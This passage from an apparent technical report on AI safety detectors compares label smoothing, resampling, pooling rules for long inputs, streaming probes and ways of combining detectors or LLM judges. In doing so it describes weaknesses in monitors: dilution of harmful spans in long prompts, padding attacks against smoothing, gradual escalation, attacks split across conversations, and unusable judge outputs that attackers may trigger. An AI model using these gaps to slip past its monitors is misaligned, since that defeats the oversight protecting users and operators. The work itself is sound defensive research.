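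Label smoothing can make rare dangers harder to rank, because the useful threshold may correspond to a very low probability. With two classes and α = 0.1, the ideal smoothed score for an item with a true probability p of being dangerous is 0.9p + 0.05. Items with true probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 are normally 4.6 logits apart. After smoothing, they score 0.0500 and 0.0509, which are only 0.02 logits apart, so a small fitting error can reverse their order.

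Logit normalization can restore much of the lost ranking in a trained model. It subtracts the mean from an item's logits, then computes confidence as the largest shifted logit divided by the overall size of the set, (Σ|v|^p)^(1/p). Here v is each shifted logit, and p is an exponent the developer chooses on held-out data. In smoothed models, mistakes tend to have a higher top logit than correct answers with the same stated probability, and normalization lowers the confidence of such items. On Xia and colleagues' image tasks, it brought smoothed models close to ordinary ones but did little for models trained without smoothing.

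This repair doesn't work for a detector with only two outputs. After the mean is subtracted, the two logits are always a and −a, so dividing the larger one by their overall size gives the same number for every item. Such a detector would have to be retrained without smoothing. Recalibration is no substitute, because methods such as temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant, mostly preserve the order of the scores. For this reason, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) conclude in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that these methods do little for selective classification.

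### Rebalancing the training data

If a model neglects the rare class because it is rare, an obvious remedy is to make it less rare during training. Random oversampling repeats dangerous examples, and undersampling throws away harmless ones. Class weights leave the data alone and multiply the loss on each dangerous example. SMOTE, a method from 2002, creates artificial examples. It picks a rare example x, finds a similar rare example z, and places a new one at a random point on the line between them:

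new example = x + u(z − x), with u drawn at random between 0 and 1

An ideal model trained on rebalanced data ranks items exactly as one trained on the original data would. If dangerous items go from 1 in 1,000 to half the training set, the model's odds that any given item is dangerous rise by a factor of 999. An item with a true 1% chance of being dangerous then scores 91%. More items pass a threshold of 0.5, so both recall and the false-alarm rate rise. Lowering the threshold on the original model would have the same effect.

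*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of retraining models with oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE on ten clinical prediction tasks covering 605,842 patients. None of the methods improved how well the models ranked patients by risk. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080. The conditions had base rates of about 2% to 35%, so they were much more common than the dangers in this report's examples.

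Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, reviewed the research on SMOTE and ran their own benchmark. They found that whether SMOTE helped depended on the measure. It beat training without resampling in 83.5% of comparisons on the geometric mean of recall and the share of harmless items passed, a measure that depends on the threshold. It did better in 49.7% of comparisons on AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and in only 34.3% on the area under the precision-recall curve. With two strong types of model, tuning the threshold beat SMOTE on the geometric mean by about 0.04.

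Some evidence favors SMOTE. In a 2019 benchmark by Kovács, which the review discusses, it raised the average AUC over 104 datasets from 0.857 to 0.900 for one type of model and from 0.812 to 0.881 for another. Moving a threshold can't change the AUC, so the gains came from better ranking. But Kovács tested relatively weak models, and Intharah and colleagues found no such gain with strong ones. They limit their conclusions to tabular data. For deep networks, they cite work in which developers got better results by training on the natural mix of examples and then retraining only the final layer on a balanced set.

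Rebalancing can also help when regularization keeps the learned weight on a rare pattern small. In the two-feature example, a class weight of 100 multiplies f by 100 for both features. This raises feature B's learned weight from 0.09 to 0.91 while A's stays close to 1, so it changes B's weight relative to A's as well as the overall level of the scores. However, it strengthens accidental patterns in the dangerous examples just as much.

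Undersampling is riskiest when positives are few. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested it on a dataset with 34 positives and 70 times as many negatives. Expected calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395 with undersampling, but only to 0.019 with SMOTE. Liu attributes the increase under undersampling to the small training set of about 50 examples, because another balanced sample of that size did equally badly. But both samples had the same inflated share of positives, so the comparison can't separate the effect of that share from the effect of sample size. Across Liu's five datasets, recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data cut their average calibration error from 0.061 to 0.021, but SMOTE's small gain in AUC disappeared.

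Developers who undersample often correct the model's probabilities with a formula. If they kept a share s of the harmless examples and the model gives a probability p, the corrected value is sp/(sp − p + 1). In *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) tested this formula with random forests, which average many decision trees, on Canadian wildfire records in which only 0.06% of the entries were fires. The predicted number of fires varied by more than 40% with settings that should have made no difference, and they recommend learning the correction from data instead.

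### When restraint helps rare cases

Too little regularization can also hurt the rare class. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025), in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*, studied linear classifiers with nearly as many features as training examples, or more. A probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, can be in this position. With so many features, the classifier can fit chance patterns in the training data that put every example on the correct side, even if the two classes really overlap. It can shift examples only so far in total, but because the rare examples are few, it can shift each of them a long way. The rare class therefore looks well separated in training, but the classifier does badly on rare cases in new data. In their simulations, the miss rate for the rare class approached 100% as it became rarer, while the error rate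 on the common class approached zero.

One popular remedy requires a wider margin between the decision boundary and the rare class. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for the classifier they study, this changes only the constant added to every score, which has the same effect as moving the threshold. An operator who sets the threshold by an alarm budget therefore gains nothing from it.

Changing what the model optimizes gives stronger results. Group-robust training divides the examples into groups and minimizes the loss of the group with the highest loss, instead of the average. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that this method failed on its own in large networks because they fitted every training example, which left no loss to reduce in any group. Adding unusually strong weight decay or early stopping raised accuracy on the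 worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high.

These findings are consistent with those on rare tokens if rare tokens and rare groups fail for different reasons. A rare token needs its own weights, which weight decay shrinks. A rare group may instead fail because the model learns a shortcut that works for the majority. Suppose most dangerous prompts in a training set are rude and a few are polite. A large model can learn to detect rudeness and memorize the polite exceptions, and it will then miss new dangerous prompts that are polite. Regularization makes memorizing harder, and group-robust training keeps the model from ignoring the polite prompts, so together they favor features that the rude and polite dangerous prompts share.

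Later experiments mostly support the combination. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a variant of group-robust training to a 3-billion-parameter language model and reports lower validation loss in all nine groups with a weight decay of 0.1 than with 0.01. *Elastic Representation* (2025) penalizes a model's internal representation instead of its weights. As the penalty grew, accuracy on the minority groups in a celebrity photo dataset rose until it exceeded the average accuracy.

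The right strength of regularization depends on other training settings. In *Rank2Replace* (2026), raising weight decay from 0 to 0.1 under group-robust training increased worst-group accuracy from 53.4% to 58.2% at one learning rate but reduced it from 58.3% to 49.3% at a learning rate ten times higher. With another training method, the same increase in weight decay raised worst-group accuracy from 51.1% to 60.5% while average accuracy stayed at about 72%, so a developer tracking only the average would have missed the improvement.

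Group-robust training can also reduce accuracy on the majority groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) applied it to a classifier that got nearly all minority examples wrong in an artificial image task. Afterwards the classifier got about half of them right, but its accuracy on the majority groups fell. None of these experiments used a safety detector, and the method works only if the groups are known in advance, so it can't be used for dangers that nobody has thought of.

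### Detectors that learn only what is normal

Some anomaly detectors learn from normal activity alone and flag whatever doesn't fit. An autoencoder, for example, compresses each item into a few numbers and rebuilds the item from them, and the rebuilding error serves as the danger score. Failing to learn rare patterns helps these detectors, because items with those patterns then fit poorly and get flagged.

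Suppose a monitor records how many files an AI agent opens and how many it closes, and the two numbers normally match. An autoencoder that can store only one number can store their average. It then rebuilds a normal record of (2, 2) perfectly, but rebuilds an abnormal record of (3, 1) as (2, 2). The squared error is 1 + 1 = 2, so it flags the abnormal record. An autoencoder that can store two numbers can copy its input, so its error is zero for both records and it misses the anomaly.

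Regularization also helps if the supposedly normal training data contains a few attacks. A flexible autoencoder may learn to rebuild them. With regularization, rebuilding so few examples reduces the training error too little to offset the penalty, which is also why feature B got a small weight. However, regularization also causes more false alarms on rare but harmless activity, such as a yearly backup that opens thousands of files at once.

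### Checking a change in training

A developer can tell whether to strengthen or weaken regularization by comparing the model's recall on a rare kind of danger in the training data and in held-out data. If the model catches most of the training examples but few of the held-out ones, it is overfitting, and stronger regularization may help. If it misses even the training examples, regularization may be too strong, training may have stopped too early, or the labels may be wrong. It makes sense to vary weight decay and the learning rate together, because they interact, and to repeat each run with several random seeds.

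Developers should compare the recall of each version at the same false-alarm rate. Otherwise, rebalancing will look like an improvement merely because it raises all the scores. Reporting recall and loss separately for each kind of danger, as Pinto and colleagues did for tokens, keeps results on the common kinds from hiding a decline on the rare ones.

In selective classification, a more accurate model can look better at ranking its errors just because it makes fewer. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) corrects for this by measuring the excess area under the risk-coverage curve. This is the area under the curve minus the smallest area possible at the model's accuracy, so a perfect ranking scores zero at any accuracy.

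Developers should split off the test data before resampling. If SMOTE runs first, it can build training examples from test examples and make the results look too good. Intharah and colleagues checked the full text of 110 published applications and found that 46 contained this mistake.

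## Scoring long inputs: averages, maxima and moving windows

Many detectors score a text token by token, but the operator needs one decision about the whole input. Pooling combines the token scores into a single score. The pooling rule matters most for long inputs, such as a prompt with a code repository pasted into it, because the harmful part may be one sentence among a million tokens.

### Five pooling rules

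Suppose the 20 tokens of a harmful request score +5 each, every other token scores −2, and the detector flags an input whose pooled score is above 0. Averaging gives a 40-token prompt containing the request a score of +1.5, so the detector flags it. If the user pastes the same request into a document to make a 10,000-token prompt, the mean falls to −1.986 and the detector misses it. A lower threshold would hardly help, because a harmless document has a mean of −2, only 0.014 lower, and the means of real documents vary by much more than that across topics.

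Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, since the pooled score stays at +5 however long the document is. But suppose one harmless token in 100,000 also scores +5 by accident. About 1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs would then contain such a token, as would nearly all harmless million-token inputs.

The other three rules are compromises. The table gives their formulas and shows how each rule scores two 10,000-token inputs, one with the harmful request and one with a single harmless spike. In the formulas, z_t is the score of token t, n is the number of tokens, and sums run over all tokens.

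| Rule | Pooled score | Harmful request | Harmless spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Σ z_t / n | −1.99 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | largest z_t | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Attention-weighted average | Σ exp(q_t) z_t / Σ exp(q_t) | −1.73 | −1.99 |
| Exponential moving average | largest e_t, where e_t = αz_t + (1 − α)e_(t−1) | 5.0 (α = 0.5) or 4.1 (α = 0.1) | 1.5 (α = 0.5) or −1.3 (α = 0.1) |
| Maximum of rolling means | largest m_t, where m_t averages z_t and the w − 1 scores before it | 5.0 (w = 10) | −1.3 (w = 10) |

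In attention weighting, the detector learns a relevance score q_t for each token and gives relevant tokens more weight. Under the table's assumptions, the harmful tokens and the spike have a q_t 3 higher than other tokens, so each of them counts about 20 times as much. The harmful tokens then get 95% of the total weight in the 40-token prompt but only 4% in the 10,000-token prompt, so attention weighting delays dilution but doesn't prevent it.

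An exponential moving average gives the newest token weight α and older tokens progressively less. With α = 0.5, a lone spike still raises a false alarm, but with α = 0.1 it doesn't. A rolling mean over ten tokens keeps the harmful run at +5 and reduces the lone spike to −1.3. The mean exceeds zero only if at least three of the ten tokens score +5. Independent spikes almost never occur that close together, but spikes in real text can cluster, for instance in a harmless article that keeps naming toxins.

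### Tests on million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested these rules at Google DeepMind on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. The training set contained 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that built up over several conversation turns. For the long tests, the researchers surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

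The team trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. It set the thresholds on the same data, weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic much more heavily than misses.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
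| Linear, exponential moving average (α = 0.5) | 11.37% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Attention-weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0% |
| Trained with attention, tested with a hard maximum | 8.35% | 0% | 43.97% |
| Rolling window of ten tokens (selected probe) | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention-weighted average, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

All six probes missed between 8% and 14% of short attacks. The two that averaged over the whole input missed nearly all long attacks unless they had been trained on long inputs. The hard-maximum probe caught every long attack but flagged almost half of the harmless prompts. The selected probe computes an attention-weighted average within each ten-token window, then takes the highest of these averages.

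The probes have different false-alarm rates, so these miss rates don't show how they would compare at the same alarm budget. Small differences may also be due to chance. The selected probe probably missed seven attacks and the moving average four, since the miss rates of all five probes trained only on short inputs match whole numbers of misses out of 231 attacks. Neither problem could explain the gap between 3% and 88%.

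Results with the maximum also varied widely. Training a probe with the maximum from the start reduced the false alarm rate on long prompts to 7.76%. A larger version of that probe, with 20 sets of learned weights, flagged 82.14% of long harmless prompts but only 1.12% of short ones, so a test on short prompts would have barely revealed the problem.

Attention weighting can work at this length when the probe is trained on long inputs. But the activations for such inputs didn't fit in the memory of the team's processors, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe did about as well with training only on short inputs. An automated search that started from the attention probe and used some feedback from long inputs also produced designs that take a maximum over tokens.

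Detectors that don't pool token scores can miss attacks in long inputs too. Kramár and colleagues also asked language models to judge the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6.06% of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55.41%.

Kramár and colleagues found that attention-weighted averages ranked texts slightly better than maxima or rolling windows did on public classification tasks, such as sorting news by topic, where the test texts resembled the training texts. For short texts, a simpler rule may be better still. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares pooling rules on texts of at most 512 tokens. Using only the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens, probably because a language model's activations at the last token already draw on everything before it. Averaging over the reply alone gave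 0.932, so much of the mean's shortfall came from including the prompt.

### Training a probe that scores text as it appears

A streaming probe scores each token while the model is still writing, so the system can stop a harmful reply partway through. Stopping at the first score above the threshold has the same effect as taking the maximum over all positions, so the risk of a false alarm grows with every token.

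Training such a probe is awkward because the labels usually apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful later. If every token takes the label of its exchange, the paragraph counts as harmful in one and harmless in the other. Ordinary training then pushes the probe toward giving the paragraph a 0.5 probability of being harmful.

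For Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues changed the training in two ways. First, they replaced each token's logit with s_t, the average of the latest 16 logits. Second, they weighted the loss at each position by

w_t = exp(s_t / τ) / Σ exp(s_u / τ)

where the sum runs over all positions u in the exchange and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. They used τ = 1. If 20 of 1,000 positions have a smoothed score of +5 and the rest −2, those 20 get 96% of the weight, compared with 2% in an ordinary average.

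This weighting makes training concentrate on the passages that already score as most harmful. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening therefore has little effect on training. High scores in a harmless exchange are mistakes, so training pushes them down.

Cunningham and colleagues tested both changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to attack the system, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. They let every probe flag 0.1% of WildChat. Each change alone reduced the number of missed attacks, and using both reduced it the most. Windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and probes with much shorter or longer windows missed more attacks.

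They also tried training on the highest score so far in each exchange, which resembles how a streaming probe is used. This did worse, perhaps because each training update then uses only one position. In use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window and requires storing only one number between tokens.

Engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group later reproduced the weighted loss on another model, using the same data and probe design for every method. In their *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the weighted loss raised the average F1 score from 0.854, with equal weights for all tokens, to 0.865. It also raised the AUC for separating harmful tokens from harmless ones from 0.923 to 0.948. The tests included replies that turn harmful only after a long safe passage. These results support the weighting, although neither metric measures recall at a very low false-alarm rate.

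According to the report, the weighting can amplify noise early in training, when the scores are nearly random. The report's method therefore starts with equal weights and gives high-scoring tokens more weight as the scores spread out. This raised the F1 score to 0.873 but left the token-level AUC unchanged at 0.948.

More detailed labels are another solution. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, had a language model divide logs of AI agents' work into chunks and label each chunk. Probes trained on these labels were much better at locating harmful requests than probes trained on one label per log. They scored 0.900 against 0.641 on a measure that covers false-alarm rates up to 10% (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the probe trained on whole-log labels was slightly better at telling which logs contained any harm, with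 0.958 against 0.947. Chunk labels are therefore most useful when the system has to intervene at the right moment.

### When smoothing removes noise and when it removes the signal

A simple calculation shows how wide a window should be. Suppose a harmful run of L tokens scores d higher than harmless text, and token scores vary independently with standard deviation σ. Averaging over w tokens reduces the standard deviation to σ/√w. The run keeps its full lead of d as long as the window fits inside it. In a wider window the lead shrinks to dL/w. Measured in standard deviations, the lead is

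d√w / σ if w ≤ L, and dL / (σ√w) if w > L

The signal-to-noise ratio is largest when the window is as long as the harmful passage. Averaging over a window of w tokens improves on no smoothing when the passage is longer than √w tokens. A 16-token window therefore raises the ratio for a harmful passage of more than four tokens and lowers it for a shorter one. In practice, smoothing removes less noise than this calculation suggests, because neighboring scores tend to rise and fall together.

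That fits the results for Constitutional Classifiers++, where attackers wanted detailed instructions, so a harmful reply would usually run to many tokens. It also suggests caution about smoothing scores for AI agents, because a command that deletes a database may be only a few tokens long. When Alfano and colleagues chose settings for six kinds of probe on agent logs, they tried no smoothing and a four-token window, and four of the six did best without smoothing.

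A short window is not enough to handle harmless text with many technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found that probes trained with the weighted loss still raised false alarms on ordinary discussions of biology. They instead train on the average score of the eight highest-scoring 16-token windows, so that one window can't decide the outcome. However, the windows may overlap, and eight adjacent ones cover only 23 tokens, so a single short passage can still decide the outcome.

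He and colleagues also added a penalty for uneven scores within an exchange. The table shows results for probes on three language models, tested on chemical weapons prompts and measured by a version of AUC that emphasizes low false-alarm rates.

| Training method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted loss from Constitutional Classifiers++ | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Eight highest windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
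| Same, with penalty on harmless exchanges | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Same, with penalty on all exchanges | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

Applying the smoothing penalty only to harmless exchanges helped slightly. Extending it to harmful exchanges canceled the gain, and on two of the three models made results worse than no penalty. A harmful exchange can have harmless text between the request and the answer, and the penalty discourages the high scores that mark each of them. The differences are small, and on Llama they are within the variation between training runs, but they are consistent with smoothing removing noise from harmless text and signal from harmful text.

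The same tests included a rolling-window attention probe like the one Google DeepMind selected. It scored only 70.1 on Llama, well below the weighted loss, so its success on million-token code prompts doesn't make it the best choice elsewhere. He and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the smoothing could insert harmless text to dilute the scores.

### Harm spread over a long conversation

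A short window can miss harm that is spread thinly. Suppose every tenth token of a 10,000-token conversation scores +5 and the rest score −2. Every ten-token window then averages −1.3, the same as a window around a lone spike, so the detector never raises an alarm.

A long average works much better here. If token scores vary with a standard deviation of 3, the average of ten tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.95, which is more than the 0.7 difference between the conversation's average and that of harmless text. The average of 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the same difference is 23 standard deviations. In practice the advantage is smaller, because harmless conversations differ in their averages, and a long discussion of network security might also average −1.3. An operator could use both a short window and a long average, each with its own threshold, but the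 two would have to share the alarm budget.

Neither average helps if no single part of the conversation scores high. Some attackers start with innocent questions and escalate gradually, so each message looks acceptable on its own. *DeepContext* (2026) argues that detectors which judge one turn at a time can't catch this, because the latest turn may not contain everything needed to judge it. Probes are less limited, since the language model's activations can reflect earlier turns.

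Even so, the Gemini probes did poorly on escalating conversations. The selected probe missed 26.25% of them and wrongly flagged 11.48% of harmless conversations about security. The exponential moving average missed only 5.41% but flagged 75.41% of the harmless ones. The probe trained on long inputs still missed 29.34%. The training data for all of these probes contained very few such attacks.

A probe can also learn what to remember. An exponential moving average discounts earlier tokens at a fixed rate, while a recurrent probe keeps a set of running values and learns how much of them to replace based on each new token. It can retain information about a suspicious request through thousands of routine tokens. Alfano and colleagues built a recurrent probe for an AI agent and tested it on 6,282 logs with a median length of about 19,000 tokens. They set thresholds to flag at most 1% of harmless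 validation logs.

| Probe | Harmful chunks found | Harmful logs found | Harmless logs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 65.0% | 80.2% | 0.98% |
| No memory | 50.3% | 75.7% | 0.98% |
| Attention-weighted average | 43.4% | 71.0% | 1.04% |

The false-alarm rates on whole logs are nearly equal, so the differences in recall are meaningful. Memory helped more with finding each harmful chunk than with finding the logs that contained one, probably because a log needs only one detectable chunk to be flagged. All the probes did worse on chunks later in a log, but those chunks also differed in content, so length may not be the only cause.

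Attackers can also divide a harmful task among many separate conversations, and no rule that pools scores within one conversation can combine the pieces. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) tests a monitor that carries information from one conversation to the next. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it reached 85.0% recall at a false-alarm rate of 4.30%, compared with 9.01% for a standard monitor at the same recall. Both rates are far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for their probes.

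## Combining several detectors or judges

An operator can also run several detectors on the same item and combine their outputs into one decision. The detectors in such an ensemble may be copies of one model, models from different companies, or different kinds of tools, such as a probe and a text classifier. Combining them is difficult for the same reason as pooling the tokens of a long input, because one high score among many low ones may be an accident or the only sign of danger.

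### Six combination rules

Some rules combine the detectors' scores. Others count votes, where each detector votes to flag an item if its score is above its own threshold. The table applies six common rules to an item that one of 20 detectors scores at 10 and the other 19 score at 0. The detectors form five groups of four, and each has a threshold of 5.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
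| Average | Mean of all scores | 0.5 |
| Maximum | Highest score | 10 |
| Average-of-maximum | Highest score in each group, then the mean across groups | 2 |
| Majority vote | Flags the item if more than half of the detectors do | Not flagged |
| Any-flag | Flags the item if at least one detector does | Flagged |
| Minority veto | Flags the item if a set number of detectors do, fewer than half | Not flagged if the number is two or more |

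If all detectors share one threshold, each vote rule is the same as comparing a single score with that threshold. The any-flag rule uses the maximum score, a two-vote veto uses the second-highest, and a majority vote among five detectors uses the median. The median of the five can't rise above the second-highest score, however high a lone detector scores an item.

Averages and maxima make sense only if the scores share a scale. If one detector's scores run from 0 to 1 and another's from 0 to 1,000, the second will dominate the average and determine nearly every maximum. The usual remedy, Z-normalization, replaces each score x with (x − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that detector's scores. This equalizes the typical spread but not the extremes. A detector that occasionally gives harmless items scores 6σ above its mean will still cause most of the false alarms when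 the scores are combined by taking the maximum. An operator with plenty of harmless data can instead replace each score with the share of harmless items that score at least as high, so that a given value is equally unusual among harmless items for every detector.

Averaging probabilities can give a different answer from averaging logits. If two detectors give an item probabilities of 0.9 and 0.0001, the mean probability is 0.45, but the mean logit corresponds to a probability of 0.03. Averaging logits gives more weight to confident detectors, including one that is confidently wrong about a dangerous item.

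### Counting votes

Five judges make mistakes independently of one another. Each wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and detects 90% of cases of a common danger and 30% of cases of a rare one.

| Votes required | Harmless items flagged | Common danger caught | Rare danger caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 1% | 90% | 30% |
| 1 of 5 (any-flag) | 4.9% | over 99.9% | 83.2% |
| 2 of 5 (minority veto) | 0.1% | over 99.9% | 47.2% |
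| 3 of 5 (majority) | 0.001% | 99.1% | 16.3% |

Compared with a single judge, the majority vote raises recall on the common danger from 90% to 99.1% but lowers recall on the rare danger from 30% to 16.3%. As with human raters, voting strengthens whichever answer each judge is more likely to give. If the rare danger makes up 5% of all dangerous items, overall recall rises from 87% to 95%, and an operator who looks only at that figure will miss that recall on the rare danger has fallen by almost half.

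The two-vote veto has higher recall than a single judge on both dangers and cuts false alarms by a factor of ten, because two independent judges rarely make the same mistake on a harmless item. But the table doesn't show that the veto is better than the majority vote, which produces only about a hundredth as many false alarms as the veto. The majority vote leaves so much of the alarm budget unused that its judges could each flag items more readily.

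### Comparing the rules at the same false-alarm rate

Suppose five detectors give harmless items scores that are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To make the comparison fair, each rule for combining the scores gets the threshold at which it flags 0.1% of harmless items. One kind of danger raises a single detector's score by 4 and leaves the other four unchanged. Another raises all five by 2.

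The average of five scores has a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45, so its threshold is 3.09/√5, or 1.38. A signal of 4 in one detector raises the average by only 0.8, so averaging catches the item only if random variation adds at least the remaining 0.58, which happens about 10% of the time. A signal of 2 in all five detectors raises the average by 2, and averaging catches about 92% of these items.

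When the detectors are combined by taking their maximum score, each gets a fifth of the alarm budget, or 0.02%, which puts the threshold at 3.54. A signal of 4 in a single detector exceeds this threshold about 68% of the time. If all five detectors have a signal of 2, each exceeds it 6% of the time, and at least one does 27% of the time.

| Rule, at a 0.1% false-alarm rate | One detector sees a signal of 4 | All five see a signal of 2 |
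|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | 92% |
| Maximum, or any-flag | 68% | 27% |
| Two-vote veto | 4% | 62% |
| Majority vote | 1% | 73% |
| Average and maximum, each with half the alarm budget | at least 61% | at least 88% |

The majority vote is the worst rule here for a danger that only one detector can detect, because two of the other detectors also have to flag the item by accident. The two-vote veto is only slightly better. The veto did well on the rare danger in the voting example because all five judges had some chance of detecting it. It therefore helps with dangers that every judge can detect but often misses. The any-flag rule or the maximum is needed when only one specialist can detect the danger.

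An operator who doesn't know which kind of danger to expect can use both the average and the maximum, and flag an item if either exceeds its threshold. Limiting each rule to a false-alarm rate of 0.05% keeps the total at or below 0.1%. In this example, the pair comes within a few percentage points of the better rule in each column.

As with smoothing windows, more than √n of n detectors must pick up an equally strong signal for their average to outperform a single detector that picks it up. With five detectors, that means at least three.

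### Experiments with outlier ensembles

Outlier detection looks for unusual items, usually without any labels, so researchers can't easily tell which detectors deserve more weight. Rayana, Zhong and Akoglu (2016), in *Sequential Ensemble Learning for Outlier Detection*, explain the effect of combining detectors with a theory that Aggarwal and Sathe adapted from ordinary classification. If someone retrained a detector on many samples of data, its score for a given item would vary from one version to the next. Variance measures this spread. Bias is the gap between the average of those scores and the right answer. The expected squared error is then

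bias² + variance + noise that no detector can remove

Averaging several detectors reduces variance, because their random errors partly cancel, but it doesn't by itself reduce bias. If most of the detectors can't detect a certain kind of outlier, its average score will be low every time. Taking the maximum can reduce this bias, since one sensitive detector is enough to give the outlier a high score, but it also picks out the largest random error and so increases variance.

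In *DCSO*, Zhao and Hryniewicki (2018) compared the rules on ten public datasets. They built 20 versions of a detector called Local Outlier Factor, which compares how closely packed the data is around an item and around its neighbors. The versions differed only in how many neighbors they considered. The table gives results for two of the datasets, with precision measured among the top-ranked items.

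| | Average | Maximum | Average-of-maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter: AUC | 0.778 | 0.848 | 0.812 |
| Letter: precision | 25.1% | 35.5% | 29.5% |
| Thyroid: AUC | 0.969 | 0.939 | 0.962 |
| Thyroid: precision | 39.4% | 25.9% | 37.3% |

In the Letter data, the outliers lie scattered among normal items, and averaging seems to have diluted the scores of the few detectors that could find them. In the Thyroid data, taking the maximum score made the ranking much worse. The maximum had a higher AUC than the average on six of the ten datasets and a lower AUC on the other four.

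A larger experiment gave similar results. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *LSCP*, used 50 versions of the same detector on 20 datasets. The maximum and the average-of-maximum both had a higher AUC than the average on the same 11 datasets. Average-of-maximum was more consistent, as it never had the lowest AUC of the three rules on any dataset in either experiment. Taking the maximum within each group lets a sensitive detector contribute, and averaging across groups limits the effect of one bad score. Averaging first and then taking the maximum worked less well in some of the team's tests, which they attribute to information lost to "blunting" in the first average.

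The same team tried choosing different detectors for each item. Their method finds similar items in the training data and keeps the detectors whose scores on those items best match the panel's combined scores. Its strongest version had the highest AUC on 13 of the 20 datasets. On Thyroid, its average precision, a summary of precision across thresholds, was 0.465, compared with 0.405 for the plain average. On Letter, it was 0.241, compared with 0.316 for the plain maximum. Because the method judges detectors by their agreement with the panel, it may discard one that is right when the others are wrong.

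These results are only a rough guide to safety monitoring. Outliers made up 1% to 40% of the items in these datasets, and neither experiment measured recall at a very low false-alarm rate. In both experiments, a statistical test showed differences among the methods as a whole but couldn't identify which pairs differed.

### Panels of LLM judges

Many developers now use LLM judges, language models that receive an item and written instructions and return a verdict. Panels of judges usually decide by majority vote, which works badly when every judge tends to approve items.

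*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in 14 language models. Each model judged feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high school students. Human experts had marked about 7.5% of the feedback items as invalid, for example because the feedback suggested a wrong fix. Most judges caught fewer than 25% of the invalid items. They also wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of the valid ones, so their overall accuracy looked good.

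A majority vote of the 14 judges caught 19.2% of invalid items. A minority veto, which flagged an item if at least four judges did, caught 30.9%. The veto wrongly flagged 4.5% of valid items, so at this base rate about 36% of its flags were correct. Jain and colleagues don't give the majority vote's false-alarm rate alongside its recall, so it's unclear whether the veto would still catch more at the same false-alarm rate. Choosing the four-vote threshold also required labelled data, so an operator with very few known positives would have trouble choosing it reliably.

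Requiring even fewer votes to flag an item would have helped only up to a point. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback items were missed by all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. All 14 judges approved only about 58% of the valid items. Flagging an item whenever any judge flagged it would therefore have caught at most about three quarters of the invalid items and might have wrongly flagged as much as 42% of the valid ones.

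Almost 10% of the judges' outputs in the experiment were unusable, often because a judge had not copied the feedback correctly into its answer. An unusable output effectively counts as a flag under a rule that requires eight approvals, but as an approval under a veto that counts flags. A monitor needs a deliberate policy for unusable outputs, because an attacker may be able to cause them.

### Correlated errors

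The voting example assumed that judges make independent mistakes. If n judges each have an error variance of σ², and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation this is σ²/n, the usual benefit of averaging. With perfect correlation it is σ², the same as for one judge. Dividing σ² by the variance gives the number of independent judges that would reduce noise equally well, known as the number of effective votes:

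n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

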